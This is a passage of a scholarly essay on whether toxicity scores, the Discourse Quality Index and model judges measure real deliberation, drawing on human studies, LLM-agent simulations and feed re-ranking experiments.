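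Other studies have found that rudeness prompts people to post and take part. Rossini's review suggests how rudeness can both draw people in and drive them away, because heated debate attracts those who enjoy conflict and repels those who avoid it. A rude forum could therefore keep the same number of comments while losing people who dislike conflict. That would harm deliberation, which depends on open participation.

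The case for using a toxicity score to predict whether a comment will drive people out of a discussion is stronger than the case for using it to measure respect, because the definition of toxicity refers to people leaving. The study of incivility in public health debates chose Perspective for that reason. But the crowd workers who labelled the training data were guessing who would leave, and nobody checked their guesses against who did. Readers also differ in what they consider toxic. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic.

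That difference matters most when a comment is about a few of its readers. Suppose 100 tenants follow the panel's forum, including five refugees whose vote the forum is discussing. After Ms Reid's comment, 30 tenants stop reading, none of them refugees. After Mr Ames's comment, seven stop reading, including four of the five refugees. A score that predicted departures perfectly would be 0.30 for Ms Reid and 0.07 for Mr Ames, even though most of the refugees left after his comment.

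A departure can also be a good outcome. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found that replies arguing against hate on Reddit were generally toxic, and that newcomers who received them were more likely to leave the hate groups than to continue. It found no significant link between a reply's toxicity and its effectiveness. However, toxic replies drew more toxic responses in the same thread, which is a fair reason to ask Ms Reid to calm down. An organiser could use a toxicity score to decide when to ask, as long as she also had another way of noticing Mr Ames.

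## Whether high-scoring talk shows that a group has deliberated

Suppose a city uses an AI model that correctly scores justification and respect in every speech at a tenants' panel meeting. Officials usually want to know more, such as whether the panel deliberated well enough for the council to rely on its advice. To answer that, someone has to combine the scores into a verdict on the whole meeting, and then argue that groups who talk this way have also reasoned together.

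### Combining the categories

The DQI has no rule for combining its seven categories. Steenbergen and colleagues added up the ones that varied and correlated in the Commons debate, so a different debate could require adding up different categories. Researchers who need a single score have chosen their own rules, and the choice can determine which meeting scores higher.

Take two invented meetings of the tenants' panel, scored from 0 to 10.

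| Meeting | Justification | Respect | Replies to others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | 3 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Thursday | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |

A plain average favours Monday, because a point for respect counts as much as a point in any other category, and Monday's good arguments outweigh its contempt. *From Argument to Deliberation* (Okuhara and Ito, 2025) uses this rule with five categories adapted from the DQI.

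Another rule adds up standardised scores, which measure how far each result lies from the average in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation). In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 American adults each discussed a political issue with a chatbot. The researchers scored their messages for gratitude, hedging, questions, toxicity, responsiveness, elaboration and positive tone, then standardised the seven scores and summed them, subtracting toxicity. A participant whose messages are unusually toxic can therefore offset this by being unusually elaborate. Elaboration and responsiveness had a correlation of about 0.54, which the researchers attributed to longer messages being more responsive, so the sum partly counts length twice.

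Standardising also makes a meeting's score depend on the other meetings in the sample. Monday leads Thursday by three points each on justification and replies, and trails by four on respect. If the standard deviations across the city's meetings are 3 for justification, 3 for replies and 1 for respect, Monday's standardised lead is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so Thursday wins by 2. If the standard deviation for respect is 4 instead, Monday wins by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 with the same raw scores.

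A single total can also hide real changes in the talk. Participants whose chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed with them wrote messages that were more elaborate (by 0.38 standard deviations) and more responsive (by 0.32) than those of people whose chatbot agreed with them. They were also less positive, and probably less grateful and less inquisitive. The overall index rose by only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it would be misleading to report that the quality of discussion stayed the same.

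Scudder's lexical scale for listening suggests a third rule, in which a later requirement counts only once a meeting has met the earlier ones. If the panel had to score at least 5 for respect before its arguments counted, Thursday would win however good Monday's arguments were. Many deliberative theorists would like this result, since they think that good reasons cannot make up for contempt. But the rule makes the result depend heavily on the first requirement. If the judge mistakes manners for respect, Mr Ames passes and Ms Reid fails whatever else her comment contains, whereas an average would at least reduce the effect of the mistake.

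Real discussions differ in the same way as the invented ones. Bächtiger and Lindell compare 943 speeches from Europolis, the 2009 poll in which European citizens discussed migration, with 4,805 speeches from four national parliaments. About 39 per cent of the parliamentary speeches had sophisticated justifications, against 10 per cent at Europolis, but 24 per cent were disrespectful, against 4 per cent. The politicians therefore score higher overall if the two measures count equally, and the citizens score higher if respect counts double.

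### Poor speeches in a good forum

All three rules calculate a forum's quality from the quality of its parts. Theorists who take a systemic approach, such as Bächtiger and Parkinson, object that a political system can deliberate better than any of its parts. Fleuß, Helbig and Schaal (2018), in *Four Parameters for Measuring Democratic Deliberation*, describe deliberative quality as an emergent property of the political system that nobody can calculate by adding up separate discussions. They criticise the deliberative index of Varieties of Democracy, a project that rates countries' political systems, because the index mostly covers formal debate among elites and uses a weighted sum that ignores how one discussion affects another.

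Their alternative would weight each place of discussion by transmission, meaning how many of its ideas, reasons and resolutions reach other places, and how many places they reach. A computer could search minutes and reports for citations, and researchers could trace a few topics by hand to check the count. The alternative would also have to settle how far a strong discussion in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Adding scores would let a careful committee compensate for a chaotic hearing, whereas multiplying them would make the total zero if any one score were zero.

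Ms Farrell's hearing is a difficult case for this proposal. Suppose the inspectors' report quotes her story about the open window and the local paper picks it up. Her hearing then gets a heavy weight, but its DQI score is low, so it pulls down the city's weighted average. The more people the hearing informed, the more it would lower the city's score. Fleuß and colleagues also recommend leaving storytelling out of the measurement because they fear concept stretching. And counting transmissions would give a catchy falsehood about tenants as much weight as a sound reason.

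The general objection still holds despite these difficulties, because it does not depend on anyone having a good formula. It also limits the defence that observable talk is at least necessary for deliberation. A low score may count against one meeting, but it is weak evidence about whether the council reached its decision through a good process. Bächtiger and Lindell make a similar point about parliaments, whose public debates may be meant to explain in detail why a policy would have a certain effect, not to change anyone's mind. If so, a low score for respect in a plenary debate isn't necessarily a defect, though the same score would be more worrying in a closed meeting.

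### Talk and its results among people

The best evidence from human scoring that high scores identify real deliberation comes from a Swiss parliamentary committee that met behind closed doors in the 1990s to discuss a new constitutional article on languages. Independent coders judged that four of its sessions came close to the deliberative ideal. Bächtiger and Lindell report DQI scores for the 100 speeches in those sessions and for all 158 speeches in the debate, which is enough to calculate the scores for the other 58.

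| Speeches | Sophisticated justification | Appeal to the common good | Explicit respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sessions judged close to ideal (100) | 68% | 31% | 39% |
| Rest of the debate (58) | 28% | 7% | 4% |

Sessions judged deliberative overall scored much higher in all three categories. The same committee was discussing the same article throughout, so neither the institution nor the topic can explain these gaps. However, the coders who made the overall judgment were also assessing the talk, and probably had similar ideas about what good talk sounds like. The table is therefore evidence that the DQI matches an expert's impression of a discussion, and weaker evidence about what the committee members were thinking.

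In an experiment in Geneva, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, compared three formats for discussing whether to extend the political rights of foreigners. Participants had to take a position at the outset in the first format, did not have to in the second, and reflected before the discussion in the third. Opinions changed most in the second format, but its participants showed no learning, deliberated poorly and were influenced most by the group.

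Flechtner cites this experiment and a 2022 study by Knobloch and Gastil for the claim that respectful and well-facilitated discussions can fail to improve what people know or how they reason. In the Geneva experiment, though, poor talk went with a lack of learning, as a supporter of the DQI would expect, yet participants still changed their opinions. A coder who had given those discussions low scores would have been right to distrust that change. The experiment is therefore a better argument against using opinion change to test for deliberation than against scoring talk.

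The chatbot study comes closer to showing a real divergence between quality scores and the effects of discussion. Participants' messages scored highest when the chatbot belonged to the other party and disagreed with them, mostly because people wrote longer and more responsive replies. Hostility toward the other party fell most when the chatbot belonged to that party and agreed with them. In those conversations, the gap between how warmly people felt toward the two parties shrank by 5.3 points more than in the comparison group. In the high-scoring conversations it shrank by 3.0 points more, and this effect vanished among participants who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance. No condition measurably moderated or hardened people's own positions on the issue, and nearly all the effects had gone a month later. Warmth toward opponents is not the same as deliberation, but organisers who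 hold discussions to produce it would choose the wrong format if they went by the quality score.

### Five agents and twelve assemblies

Language models let researchers run the same discussion hundreds of times and compare the talk with its effects. Flechtner used 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and groups that mixed models from different companies. In each run, five agents answered the assembly's survey twice. In two of the three conditions, they discussed the topic for two rounds between surveys. Agents in one of these conditions were given a short instruction to deliberate, and those in the other were given a longer one that spelled out norms such as respect and concern for the common good. In the third condition, there was no discussion. Each combination was repeated five times, for a total of 1,980 runs, 1,320 of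 them with a discussion.

The table compares people with the groups of models that received the longer instruction. The AQuA figure for models also includes the groups that received the shorter instruction.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA score | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

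The human AQuA score comes from Europolis, and the other human figures come from surveys in the 12 assemblies. Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers. The models scored about as well on AQuA as European citizens. On the other measures, they started out much more alike than people do, moved slightly apart while people moved closer together, and became only a little more consistent in how they linked considerations to preferences.

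The gap in the DRI is less certain than it looks. The models' gain is measured against groups that only repeated the survey, while the human gain is a before-and-after comparison that includes whatever people learned from experts and briefing materials. The confidence intervals also overlap, running from −0.004 to 0.076 for the models and from 0.026 to 0.196 for people. The average combines topics with very different results. The gain was about 0.24 for a question about a bridge in Fremantle, but negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for a policy on begging in Uppsala.

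The diversity result is more robust, and it explains how polite, reasoned talk can achieve so little. Flechtner found that the agents acknowledged one another, weighed considerations on several sides and built elaborate policy frameworks together, but rarely defended incompatible positions. A group with no disagreements to reconcile can score very well because no category of the DQI or AQuA measures how much its members initially disagreed.

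A pilot with 60 discussions tried to fix this by giving each agent a viewpoint drawn from real participants' survey answers. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies. In the human assemblies, agreement grew on both, and more on the policies. Flechtner infers that the models were adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions, but the evidence, from three topics and two models, is only suggestive.

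Flechtner also notes that the models' AQuA scores varied far less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 against 0.43. At least part of this gap may arise because the 1,320 model scores are for whole sessions, while the 910 human scores are probably for single speeches, since Europolis had only thirteen coded groups. A session contains ten turns, and averages of ten unrelated speeches would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 / √10 = 0.14. Turns in one session are related, so the true comparison is uncertain, but these figures don't establish that models talk more uniformly than people.

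### Agents who never heard one another

Jang and colleagues, whose coders disagreed so much about justification, tested more directly what the scores measure. They repeated their debates as monologues, in which the same agents spoke three times on the same question but each saw only its own earlier turns. The two model judges scored these monologues as they had scored the debates.

In a separate comparison, the researchers looked at "frozen" rooms, in which no agent changed sides. They had produced these rooms by telling each agent which side it was on or having it argue for that side in an opening turn.

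| Score | Debates | Sealed monologues | Live rooms | Frozen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.84 | not defined | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Agents who changed sides | | | 47% | 0% |

Agents talking to nobody scored at least as high as agents in a debate on all three DQI criteria, according to each judge separately. The turn limit may explain part of this without any fault in the scoring, because an agent with nobody to answer can use all of its two to four sentences to give its own reasons. The DQI's justification scale was never meant to distinguish a conversation from a speech. But respect was supposed to concern other people, and the monologues scored at least as high on that too.

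Reciprocity scores can distinguish a conversation from a monologue, since a monologue has nobody to reply to, so a platform that wants to know whether its users are talking to each other would do better to score reciprocity. A high score still doesn't show that the replies had any effect. Agents in the frozen rooms, where no agent changed its mind, answered specific points more often than agents in the live rooms, and 86 per cent of them gave reasons for both sides, against 61 per cent in the live rooms. One possible reason is that agents who keep disagreeing always have something to answer courteously, whereas a live room tends to drift toward one side. The table shows that scores can be high when no agent changes its mind, but it doesn't show how a change of mind affects the scores, because the frozen and live rooms also had different prompts.

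Changes of mind were an equally poor sign of interaction. Agents changed sides in 41 to 50 per cent of cases in the debates, depending on the model, and in 39 to 44 per cent of cases in the monologues. For five of the six models, the final split between sides in the debates and the monologues differed by no more than half an agent out of six, on average. Other speakers had some influence in individual rooms, mainly on the one question that divided the agents before they began, but for the most part the agents would have reached the same positions alone.

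Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their own position and varied only its label. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 75 per cent of the time when the argument had no label, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant. When it was labelled as the agent's own last remark, 93 per cent switched. Habermas wanted only the better argument to have force, but here the force of the same argument depended on who was said to have made it, and a reader would not be able to tell this from a transcript of courteous replies.

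A group can deliberate without its majority shifting, so a lack of movement is not in itself proof of failure. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens spent three days discussing whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who took a side, the share in favour of finishing them was 59.3 per cent before the session and 59.2 per cent after it. Yet the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8 per cent in the first survey to 3.3 per cent at the end, so many people made up their minds during the process, perhaps because of it. When Jang and colleagues built agents from 498 real survey records and had them discuss the reactors, support for finishing them moved by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for stopping construction. Measuring deliberation by net movement would rank some of these simulations above the real panel.

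### Ten facilitators with the same score

Okuhara and Ito give a different reason to be careful with high scores. Three agents running on Claude 3.5 discussed "one meaningful way to enrich one's life" and tried to agree on an answer, while a fourth agent facilitated. The researchers gave the facilitator ten personalities, one for the high and one for the low setting of each of five standard traits. One was cooperative and empathetic, another critical and sceptical, and another anxious. The researchers used Claude to score discussions when choosing the session length, then compared DQI scores across the ten personalities.

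The typical score was between 8.20 and 8.50 out of 10 in every condition. The researchers conclude that model discussions maintain their quality whoever leads them, but the data fit equally well with a score that barely responds to how a discussion goes. Respect scored about 9 in all ten conditions, so a fifth of the total was effectively constant. The agents also had little to disagree about in the question they were given. Without at least one condition that should clearly lower the quality, such as a facilitator who interrupts or insults people, the study can't show whether the discussions stayed equally good or the score failed to detect differences.

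Sceptical facilitators scored slightly higher than cooperative ones (8.40 against 8.20, p = 0.03), and Okuhara and Ito suggest that mild criticism produces deeper discussion. However, this was the only significant result among five comparisons, and the overall test across the ten conditions found no significant difference. If personality had no effect, at least one of five independent tests would still reach that level about 15 per cent of the time. The methods section also describes three sessions per condition, but the results section describes six. It would be interesting to repeat the comparison on a contentious question. Okuhara and Ito acknowledge that nobody has validated the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) for discussions among AI agents, and they call their agents' discussions "pseudo-deliberation".

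### From models back to people

Someone who scores citizens' assemblies could reasonably reply that none of this applies to her work, because her speakers are human. A measure can work in one population because what it records goes together with what it is meant to detect, and still fail in a population where the two don't go together. Psychologists would not stop using palm sweat to test for anxiety merely because it gives absurd results for people who have just left a sauna.

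People must pay some attention to the subject and to their opponent to give a complete reason or concede the opponent's point. We can therefore reasonably expect good talk and real reasoning to go together fairly often in people, and the Swiss committee is some evidence that they do. Developers train language models to be helpful and polite, and the models produce reasons and courtesies whatever the circumstances. Experiments with models can show that high scores do not guarantee deliberation, but not how often high-scoring people have failed to deliberate.

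The boundary between the two populations is blurry, though. A councillor who reads out a prepared speech and a resident who pastes a chatbot's draft into the city's consultation page are both delivering something like a monologue, unaffected by what others say.

The monologue control would be easy to run with people. Half the members of a citizens' forum could write their three contributions alone, seeing only the question and the briefing, while the other half discussed the question in groups. Coders could then score both sets without knowing which was which. If the solitary writers scored as high as the groups on justification and respect, those scores would measure how well individuals argue rather than anything about the exchange. If the groups scored higher, supporters of the DQI would have evidence, which they currently lack, that the scores reflect the exchange.

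A separate worry about Flechtner's comparison is whether AQuA gives meaningful scores to text so unlike the German online comments it was trained on. Several of its features detect vulgarity, sarcasm and disrespect, which the model debates almost never contained. The human baseline came from Europolis, on which AQuA's developers had already tried it, so AQuA had more of a track record with the human side of the comparison than with the model side.

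AQuA's near tie between the model debates and Europolis looks odd given the hand-coded scores for Europolis. Of the Europolis speeches, 58 per cent gave either no justification or an inferior one. On the DQI's scale from 0 to 3, the figures in Bächtiger and Lindell average about 1.34. Flechtner describes the model debates as extended and well justified, so they ought to score well ahead. Yet even on justification, AQuA rates the models as only matching or approximating the human speakers.

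Jang and colleagues' coders scored similar debates on a similar scale, but their scores cannot settle whether AQuA or the reader's impression is right. The stricter coder's average for justification was almost the same as the Europolis average, while the more lenient coder's was a full level higher. The comparison is also loose, because the languages, topics and rules differed. Having the same trained coders score a sample of Flechtner's transcripts mixed with Europolis speeches would test AQuA much better than comparing two averages. Coders could probably guess which speeches came from models, so the speeches would need to be edited to a similar length and style.

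## What happens when platforms optimise for the scores

Researchers usually score a discussion after it has ended, when nobody can write differently to get a better score. A platform that ranks comments by their scores changes what people read and may, over time, change what they write. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. Goodhart's law now means, more generally, that a measure gets worse when people turn it into a target.

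### The top of the ranking

A score can mislead a platform even if no commenter knows about it. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments on the plan to inspect rented flats, and a model judge gives each one a justification score that correlates at 0.6 with how good its reasons are. A researcher can still use these scores to compare this forum with another, because the judge's errors on single comments mostly cancel out in an average of thousands, provided it makes the same kinds of error on both forums. If the platform features the 100 highest-scoring comments, the errors don't cancel out in the same way, because choosing the highest scores favours comments the judge overrated.

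If score and quality both follow a bell curve, the top 1 per cent by score average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean score. Their average quality is that figure multiplied by the correlation:

0.6 × 2.67 = 1.6

The featured comments are much better than a typical comment, but not as good as their scores suggest. About one in forty of them gives worse reasons than the average comment.

Now suppose that regular users copy the style of the featured comments. They write at greater length, thank the previous speaker, and use "because" without giving a reason. If the correlation between score and quality falls to 0.3, the top 1 per cent of comments by score will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and one featured comment in five will be worse than average. Scores would probably have risen in the meantime, so a platform that tracked only the scores would see an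 improvement.

Both correlations are invented for the example, but a simple model shows what a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would require. Let the score be the sum of a comment's quality and an unrelated bonus for style. At a correlation of 0.6, the bonus varies about 1.3 times as much as quality does, and at 0.3 it varies about 3.2 times as much. The correlation falls when some writers learn the style better than others, since equal learning would give every comment the same extra bonus without changing the ranking. The people who learn it first probably have time and schooling, and Sanders feared that such people would dominate deliberation anyway.

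### Perspective and bridging scores

Publishers have used a toxicity score in this way for years. In 2016 *The New York Times* could open only about 10 per cent of its articles to comments, because careful moderation takes time. Google's *New York Times*, a company account of the project, describes how the paper adopted Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, to open more of them. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day and measurably reducing toxicity. If Perspective also supplies the measurement, a fall in toxicity scores can mean either that people became kinder or that they learned which words it flags.

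The three uses Perspective API lists for its score differ in how much they expose it to Goodhart's law. A publisher can give commenters feedback on their own text, which shows them directly what the classifier rates poorly. It can help moderators find comments to review, though a person still makes the decision. Or it can let readers filter what they see, which gives writers little information about how their text is scored.

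Perspective will close at the end of December. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and Jigsaw will not help users switch to another. A publisher that changes classifiers but keeps its old cut-off of, say, 0.8 will remove a different set of comments, because even the best-known toxicity classifiers don't fully agree.

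Jigsaw has also built classifiers for qualities it wants to encourage. They support bridging-based ranking, which promotes content likely to appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Some bridging systems check whether users who usually disagree approve of the same item. Jigsaw's classifiers instead estimate from the text alone whether readers would find a comment curious, compassionate or well reasoned. A writer can therefore score well by sounding like someone opponents would approve of, even if no opponent actually approves.

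### Experiments with re-ranked feeds

In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024), Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, who all worked at Jigsaw, tested three of these classifiers. They built mock sections of ten comments each from the comments under two *New York Times* articles, a political opinion piece and a list of restaurants. One version kept the site's own order. The others showed the ten comments that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. The political article had 1,317 comments, so each of its re-ranked versions showed roughly the top 1 per cent.

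The 460 American news readers in the study each saw one version of both sections. For the political article, readers rated informativeness at 2.13 on a four-point scale when comments appeared in the site's order, 2.69 when they were ranked by constructiveness and 2.65 when they were ranked by curiosity. Trustworthiness rose from 1.89 to about 2.3 under both rankings. Readers also expected a newcomer to meet less hostility, but they were no more likely to say they would look at the comments on a similar article.

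Personal stories made the restaurant section more informative but made no significant difference to the political section, where readers described them as emotional or biased. A platform that tuned its political ranking to these readers would have little reason to rank Ms Farrell's account of her son's bedroom higher. Constructive comments were usually the longest, and some readers found them tiring. One reader of the restaurant section thought the "curious" comments looked like rhetorical questions, even though writers did not yet have a reason to add questions to raise their scores.

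The readers' ratings are barely independent of the scores, because Jigsaw trained the classifiers on crowd workers' judgments of whether a comment seemed constructive or curious. Both the scores and the ratings therefore reflect how comments strike a reader, so it is not very surprising that the readers noticed.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, measured an outcome further from the score, which was how participants felt toward the other party. They scored political Facebook posts on eight antidemocratic attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence, and moved high-scoring posts down a mock feed. Participants read 60 posts and then rated their feelings on a 101-point scale. In the first experiment, with 1,380 partisans and scores from human coders, animosity was about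 5 points lower than in a feed ranked by engagement. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.75 with the coders', and there was a similar drop in a second experiment, with 558 people, when GPT-4 did the scoring.

The comparison feeds weaken the case for the score. A chronological feed also lowered animosity by about 5 points compared with the engagement feed, and people who saw no feed were 8 points lower. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

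The experiment also shows that a score can be useful without measuring what it is named for. Under its instructions for "support for undemocratic practices", GPT-4 had to give a post 2 out of 3 for name-calling, emotion or exaggeration, even if the post supported no such practice. Human coders gave almost every test post a 1 on this item. GPT-4 disagreed with them on more than a quarter of the posts, for an alpha of −0.09. Moving the posts down still reduced animosity, perhaps because heated posts cause animosity whether or not they are antidemocratic. A platform could reasonably use the ranking, but it shouldn't report the scores as a measure of its users' attitudes to democracy.

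Two later studies used browser extensions to re-order posts in people's real feeds as they loaded. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used the same eight attitudes on X. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile political posts down for some of them and inserted more for others. People who saw fewer of these posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers detected no significant change in how much people posted, shared or liked.

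*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. It covered Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election, and assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative raised posts by Jigsaw's bridging scores, and another also lowered posts that scored high for insults, outrage and similar qualities. The other three raised posts that challenged party stereotypes, favoured posts that a language model predicted both parties would value, or added news from credible sources. Jigsaw partly funded the two alternatives that used its scores.

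Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Individually, only two rankings had a statistically significant effect. One combined bridging scores with lowering toxic posts, and the other added news and did not score how people spoke. Raising bridging posts alone had no detectable effect, although the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may itself be due to chance.

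| Study | Setting | Participants | Main result from surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltz and colleagues | Mock comment sections, one sitting | 460 | Political comments about half a point more informative on a four-point scale |
| Jia and colleagues | Mock political feed, one sitting | 1,380 and 558 | Animosity about 5 points lower than with an engagement feed |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Real feeds on X, ten days | 1,256 | 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts |
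| Stray and colleagues | Real feeds on three platforms, six months | 9,386 | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

Effects on feelings toward the other party get smaller as the setting becomes more realistic. This is partly because the dose differed, since Jia and colleagues' feed contained only politics and the extensions did not work on people's phones. The measures also differ slightly. Still, a platform should expect effects closer to those in the last row than the second.

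People reported all these outcomes themselves, so a ranking could not look successful merely by raising its own scores. But none of the main outcomes measured the quality of the discussion that followed.

The experiments also do not test Goodhart's law. The extensions changed what participants read, but most of the people who wrote those posts gained or lost almost no audience, so they had no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect the effect to grow if a platform adopts such a ranking, partly because creators would have an incentive to produce better posts. The same incentive could also lead them to write posts that only look better.

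Whether optimising for a score improves deliberation or only produces an imitation of it probably depends on how easy the imitation is. Deleting an insult is often the easiest way to lower a toxicity score, and it does make the post less insulting. But the easiest way to raise a curiosity score may be to add a question without wanting the answer. Scores for justification seem especially vulnerable to imitation, because model judges already respond to some surface features of reason-giving. Jia and colleagues warn that people may deliberately try to fool a deployed ranking system, so its operators need safeguards.

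### What disappears with toxic posts

Removing comments by score causes a problem even if every score is correct. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* simulates removal on 5 million American political tweets. The researchers turned each tweet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings lie close together. They then measured how far the centre and spread of the embeddings moved when they deleted tweets with high toxicity scores.

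Applying the commonly used toxicity cut-off of 0.8 removed 3 per cent of the tweets. Deleting the same number at random left the cloud unchanged. Deleting the toxic ones distorted it about as much as deleting 4 of the 67 topics at random, which would remove 6 per cent of the tweets. About 96 per cent of the distortion was a reduction in the spread, so the remaining tweets covered a narrower range of content. Tweets insulting politicians were the most affected, but discussions of racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter were also heavily affected. The overall result hardly changed when the researchers left out the tweets with insults.

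The same could happen in a local forum. If tenants swear when they write about damp, and landlords write politely about the cost of repairs, removing rude comments leaves a discussion mainly about repair costs. Even a perfectly accurate toxicity score would have this effect, because people use the rudest language about the subjects that anger them most. By Messick's rule, this effect counts against a policy of deleting high-scoring comments, but not against the validity of the score.

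The researchers also had a language model rewrite toxic tweets politely, which lowered toxicity and distorted the content less than deleting the tweets did. But in one of their examples, the original tweet lists several minorities among Barack Obama's supporters and suggests putting them all on an island together. The polite version updates the names of the groups but makes the same suggestion. Rossini's coders would call this message intolerant, and the rewrite makes it harder for a toxicity filter to catch.

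The study covers only the immediate effect. On a real platform, some people might reword their posts, and others might start writing about racism because the abuse had gone. The researchers cite an economic theory which predicts that when an organisation has several goals and can measure only one, it will put its effort into that one. A platform that tracks toxicity but not the range of subjects discussed cannot tell when that range has narrowed.

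### A trial scored by a model judge

Platforms can also use a score to choose what to do before people start talking. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short chatbot conversation improves a later discussion. They divided 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three and gave each group one of three policies to discuss by text, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent would reason. Others answered much the same questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

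The main outcome was a DQI score that Google's Gemma 4 assigned, with a category for replying to others in place of freedom from interruption. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than the control group, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Six of the seven categories alone can add up to 13 points, so the gain is small relative to the scale. Answering the questions in writing made almost no difference.

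Nearly all of the gain came from respect toward counterarguments (0.08 points), the level of justification (0.06) and constructive politics (0.05). None of the seven categories showed a statistically significant difference from the control group on its own.

Li and colleagues checked the judge by having three crowd workers score each of 108 messages. The correlation between the workers' consensus and Gemma's total score was 0.70. It was 0.74 for justification and 0.49 for respect toward counterarguments, the category with the largest gain. For respect toward groups it was only 0.05, partly because most messages got the default code.

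Imperfect agreement alone could not have produced the result. If Gemma's mistakes were unrelated to what people did before the discussion, they would add noise and make a real effect harder to detect. Mistakes that favour one condition are the concern, and they are possible here because Gemma also ran the chatbot. People who have just spent seven minutes talking with Gemma may repeat some of its phrasing in the discussion, and model judges sometimes favour text that resembles their own. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the groups similarly (correlation 0.88), but it is also a Google model and may share this preference.

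Some of the results count against this explanation. Written reflection covered the same points but did not raise scores, so people did not gain merely from a hint about what to mention. The improvement was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed at the start and close to zero in groups that agreed, as one would expect if the chatbot had prepared people to deal with opponents. However, the judge was instructed to give a message 0 for counterarguments when there were none to answer, so groups that agreed had less room to improve.

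The survey results do not depend on the judge. Straight after the chat, people who had it said they understood their opponents' reasons better than either of the other groups did, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Most such differences had faded by the end of the discussion, and people in all three conditions had changed their opinions by about the same amount overall. Li and colleagues suggest that the chat gave people early what the others later got from the discussion. It is also possible that people gained little more from the higher-scoring discussions than from the others.

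Random assignment shows that the chat changed what people wrote in a way that raises a model's DQI score. The check against crowd workers makes it fairly likely that human coders would see some improvement too. It is still unclear whether the groups reasoned together any better. Li and colleagues could test whether human coders see an improvement by having people score whole discussions without knowing which groups had used the chatbot. They could test whether the groups reasoned better by surveying participants with the Deliberative Reason Index before and after.

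These doubts would grow if a platform used the judge to choose among interventions. If it tried 20 reflection prompts on 130 groups each and none had any effect, the highest-scoring prompt would still beat the control group by about 0.16 standard deviations on average, half the gain in the trial. Testing the winner again on new groups would show that its gain was luck, but it would not catch a prompt that won because it encourages phrases the judge scores highly.

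### Against the engagement feed

There is already evidence of some harm from optimising for these scores. Toxicity classifiers give higher scores to some dialects, so people who speak them have more of their comments removed. Jia and colleagues found that hiding hostile posts behind a warning made people feel that the platform threatened free speech, without reliably reducing animosity. In Stray and colleagues' study, people reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. Korre and colleagues discuss using quality scores to decide when a facilitator should step into a live discussion, but also cite research in which unnecessary interventions increased toxicity.

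Other harms are predictions. Nobody in these studies wrote for a deliberation score over a long period, so the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 remains hypothetical. In *Refining Deliberative Standards for Online Political Communication*, Stolwijk, Oschatz and colleagues (2023) argue that deliberative norms conflict, so a system that maximises all of them, or their total, may hinder deliberation even when writers are honest. A more diverse discussion can drive away people who dislike confrontation. Demanding elaborate arguments favours established positions over new ones whose supporters have not yet had time to develop them.

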